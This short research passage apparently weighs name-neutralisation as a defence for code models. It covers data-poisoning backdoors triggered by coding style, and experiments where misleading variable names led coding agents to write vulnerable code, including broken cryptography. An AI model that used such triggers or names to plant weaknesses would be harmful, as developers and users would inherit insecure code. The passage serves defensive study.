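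Nobody seems to have directly tested standardising variable names as a defence against renaming attacks on code summaries. The nearest evidence concerns backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that some way of writing code later triggers a chosen output. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) found that imposing a uniform coding style had "very limited success" against these backdoors. Their triggers are features of style rather than names, so the result mainly suggests that standardising one aspect of code leaves attackers free to use the others.

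The NameTrap experiments on coding agents are more encouraging. Chang and colleagues found that agents wrote the targeted weakness about a fifth as often with neutral names as with misleading ones, and a defender who neutralised the names first would get roughly the same reduction. The replacements have to be neutral rather than random, because the Claude Code agent, running the open Qwen model, used broken cryptography in 60% of cases with random names. A practical tool would also have to restore the original names in whatever the agent wrote, or the new code would not fit the rest of the project.
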